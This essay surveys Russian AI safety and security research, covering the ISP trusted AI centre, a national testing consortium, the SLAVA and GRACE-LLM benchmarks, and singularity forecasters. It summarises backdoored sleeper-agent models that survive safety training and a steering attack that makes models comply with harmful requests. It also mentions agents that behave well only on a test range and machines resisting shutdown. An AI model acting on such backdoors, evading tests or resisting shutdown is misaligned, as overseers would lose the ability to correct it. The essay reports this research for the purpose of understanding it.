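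This work is closer to alignment research than it sounds, because a model with a hidden goal, like a backdoored one, would behave well until some condition was met. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used backdoors for this reason in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and found that ordinary safety training did not remove them. The Russian methods might help detect a model that had learned to misbehave on its own, though a defender looking for signs of sabotage may not think to look for a goal that nobody planted.

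The centre's testing platform has developed slowly. *Secure Development of Software That Implements AI* (Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it could test models for three kinds of attack: misleading inputs, poisoned training data and theft of private data. It handled images, video, tables and time series, but support for text classifiers was still only planned. ISP has also drafted a national standard for secure AI development, under a committee on information protection. The draft adds two processes to the existing standard for ordinary software, one for managing training data and one for protecting the training.

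In 2024 ISP, the Academy of Cryptography and a national centre for digital cryptography founded a Consortium for Research on the *Bezopasnost'* of AI Technologies, with the digital ministry's support. *The Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (Aleksandr Shoitov, 2025) describes the consortium's first regional pilots, which included a speech-recognition system in Novosibirsk, video recognition on Sakhalin and a generative model in Tatarstan. *Safe Development of AI Technologies* (Padaryan, 2025) lists the 23 members of a related working group, which include at least nine security companies but not Sber, Yandex, AIRI or Skoltech.

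The consortium now has some influence on policy. In October 2026 a government working group finished a draft concept of trust in AI. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяй, но взламывай* ("Trust, but Hack") that consortium members made up more than half of the group. Under the draft, independent laboratories would test AI systems on ranges that reproduce working conditions. For AI agents, they would check what the agent has permission to do, whether outsiders can change its instructions, and whether people can undo its actions.

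These checks would also limit the harm from an agent with a bad goal, since an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever its goal. They would not catch an agent that behaves well only on the test range. The fund that administers the consortium admits that a laboratory can vouch only for what it has tested. The concept is also only advisory.

Loss of control is a marginal topic in Russian discussions of AI safety. Shoitov's slides separate "fears" about AI, such as the idea that it might evolve and change its algorithms without outside control, from "concrete risks", which include loss of control over critical infrastructure, data leaks and damage to reputations. The public may be more worried than the officials. In a December 2024 poll that Avetisyan cites, 26% gave AI escaping human control as a reason for distrust, almost as many as the 28% who mentioned errors,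 and he comments that many such fears are justified. In September 2026 the Academy's president, Gennady Krasnikov, suggested having one AI supervise the development of another, according to Moskva 24 (2026). Barak has proposed something similar in the United States.

### Four studies from the laboratories

The companies mostly work on security, privacy and values. Sber has published a list of 70 threats to AI systems. Yandex, ISP and Sechenov University used federated learning to train a model to recognise an irregular heartbeat from electrocardiograms. In federated learning, each institution trains the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model, so patients' data stay at the institution. In August 2026 Yandex proposed to the government a national dataset for testing whether models respect spiritual and moral values, according to CNews (2026).

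ISP and the presidential academy RANEPA already have a test of this kind, called SLAVA (the Russian word for "glory"). It tests whether language models can handle sensitive subjects in a Russian context, using about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, politics and geography at three levels of provocativeness. Many of the questions come from state school exams, and Padaryan and colleagues say that the official sources are close to the Russian state's position. Avetisyan reports that language models gave few correct answers. But a model may score low because it gets the facts of Russian history wrong or because its answers reflect a different view from the examiners', and the score alone does not distinguish between the two.

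A newer system, GRACE-LLM, checks whether a model's answers are reliable. It writes tests in ten languages and rephrases each question in more than ten ways without changing the meaning. A model that can answer a question correctly should do so however it is phrased. The system can run on more than 50 models. Its builders have described how it works but not what they found.

Both tests assess a model's statements. The UK AISI replays showed that a model can call an act harmful and do it anyway, so a model could pass a morality exam and still act badly.

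AIRI, a Moscow research institute with close ties to Sber, and the university Skoltech have come closer to the English-language agenda. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Anton Korznikov and colleagues studied activation steering, in which researchers add a set of numbers to a model's internal state while it answers, for example to make it more polite. They found that adding even random numbers made several models comply with some harmful requests they normally refuse, although many regard steering as a precise and fairly safe way to control a model. Combining 20 random sets that had each worked on one request produced an attack that worked on many others.

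In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), Andrey Galichin and several of the same researchers studied what happens inside a model when it appears to reflect or hesitate. They separated the internal activity of a DeepSeek model into thousands of simpler features and looked for those that became active around words typical of reasoning. When they amplified some of these features, the model reasoned about a fifth longer and did slightly better on hard problems.

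SLAVA deals with whether models agree with official answers, and GRACE-LLM with whether they are reliable. *The Rogue Scalpel* examines how safeguards fail, and Galichin's study examines how to understand models. None of the four looks for a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, though the last two would help someone who did. Alexey Turchin, the Monoid hub and others outside these institutes have tried to fill this gap.

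### The AI Alliance's code

The clearest Russian statement about runaway AI is still the clause on recursive self-improvement in the *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) of AI Alliance Russia, an association of companies. In it, the Alliance asks signatories to work together against threats from strong AI. By January 2025 the code had 850 signatories, 42 of them foreign.

The clause is a weak safeguard. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* page describes the code as non-binding and limited to civil projects, so a military laboratory could ignore it. The clause also sets no threshold at which a developer would have to stop or tell anyone, whereas Anthropic's policy has one for AI-accelerated progress.

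Avetisyan's expectations may help explain why nobody hurried to make the clause stricter. In early 2024 he wrote that strong AI existed only in theory and would probably not arrive until the very distant future. His 2025 slides define strong AI as AI that solves problems at a human level, plans, works under uncertainty and talks in ordinary language, much of which today's best agents already do.

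### The forecasters

In September 2025 the Academy's *Vestnik*, which had printed Avetisyan's article, published nearly the opposite forecast. In *The World Is on the Threshold of the Era of Technological Singularity*, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one. Korotayev's two hyperbolas end in 2027 and 2029, so the forecast is probably partly based on them. In 2020, however, Korotayev saw no reason to expect technology to accelerate enormously around those dates.

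These researchers belong to an established network. Korotayev and Grinin work with the Academy's Eurasian Center for Big History and System Forecasting. Askar Akaev, a mathematician and former president of Kyrgyzstan, works at Moscow State University and has written forecasts with Viktor Sadovnichy, its rector since 1992. In 2023 Sadovnichy, Akaev, Ilyin, Grinin, Korotayev and a colleague edited *Reconsidering the Limits to Growth*, a report to the Russian Association of the Club of Rome. The centre's members mostly study long historical trends, though its name recalls Soviet systems analysis, whose practitioners at VNIISI modelled factories and cities for paying customers.

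The network has its own outlets, including the yearbook *Evolution*, *Journal of Globalization Studies* and the Russian journal *Philosophy and Society*, where Leonid, Anton and Igor Grinin published two long articles on AI in 2023. Bondarenko (2024), in *The Present and Future of Technological Development*, summarises their argument that attempts to limit AI will fail as long as giant corporations want to build it, and that monopoly control by states and intelligence services makes the danger worse. The Grinins proposed countermeasures but doubted they would work.

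Bondarenko's answer is more hopeful. She predicts that under a new model of development people will draw knowledge directly from the noosphere and no longer need generative AI, but she does not explain how they would do this. Biologists have also revived Vernadsky's term. *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* treats AI as a stage in the growth of the noosphere and suggests that people may have to merge with AI to survive. The form of the merger would depend on how fast AI systems acquire autonomy and something like a survival instinct. By Omohundro's argument, a machine could resist being switched off without any such instinct.

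### Whether the two groups read each other

There is little sign that the forecasters and the centre's researchers draw on each other's work. Bondarenko discusses the Grinins, newspaper reports and the UN secretary-general, but no technical research on AI safety. Avetisyan's slides quote Kant, Searle, Elon Musk and opinion polls, but none of the Big Historians. A few texts cannot settle this. A proper check would compare the references in the centre's 548 publications with those in the forecasters' journals.

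At least one article may link the two groups. *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2023), by the mathematician Aleksei Semenov, describes current events in AI as a singularity and reviews public statements of concern about it. It appeared in the same Academy journal as the trusted AI centre's founding paper. But a shared journal, like the shared *Vestnik*, shows only that each group could easily read the other's work.

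Forecasters and engineers both lose by working separately. The forecasters expect human-level AI within three years but have no experiments on how to control it. The engineers do have experiments, but planned most of them on the assumption that such AI is far away.

### Why security comes first

The trusted AI centre opened in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the chip restrictions and emigration that followed. These events cannot explain why the centre began by studying attacks, but they may explain why so little alignment research has developed alongside it.

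Russian laboratories cannot easily train the largest models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in those. But a shortage of chips does not prevent work like that of Galichin's team, which used a model with eight billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good gaming graphics card.

Foreign ties have suffered more. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped found Skoltech, ended the partnership the day after the invasion began, and the United States imposed sanctions on Skoltech that August. Some contacts survive. Developers of PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main American tools for building neural networks, have accepted more than 80 of ISP's corrections. HSE University researchers presented papers at a leading language-technology conference in Budapest in October 2026, and AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance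 are laying* (2026) describes how AIRI's work was shown at the World AI Conference in China. The effect of emigration is harder to judge because the alignment community was already tiny.

Funding and customers probably matter most. The main buyers of trusted AI are ministries and operators of critical infrastructure, who need a certificate that a system is secure. An attack test gives them a clear result. Nobody yet knows how to certify that a model has the goals its developers intended, and Padaryan and colleagues complain that people already ignore proposed rules that lack clear criteria or testing tools. The state-funded Russian Science Foundation supported Bondarenko's article through a project on the struggle for a new world order, so the state pays for both kinds of work, but for different purposes. It is unclear how much it spends on either.

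The technical work draws on institutions and mathematics from the Soviet period. FSTEC grew out of a Soviet commission set up in 1973 to counter foreign technical espionage. ISP is named after Viktor Ivannikov, who helped write an operating system for the BESM-6, the computer on which Aleksandrov later simulated nuclear winter. Avetisyan credits Kolmogorov with mathematics that helped justify machine learning. Kolmogorov's 1961 remarks about goals that no designer sets have had far less effect on the centre's programme.
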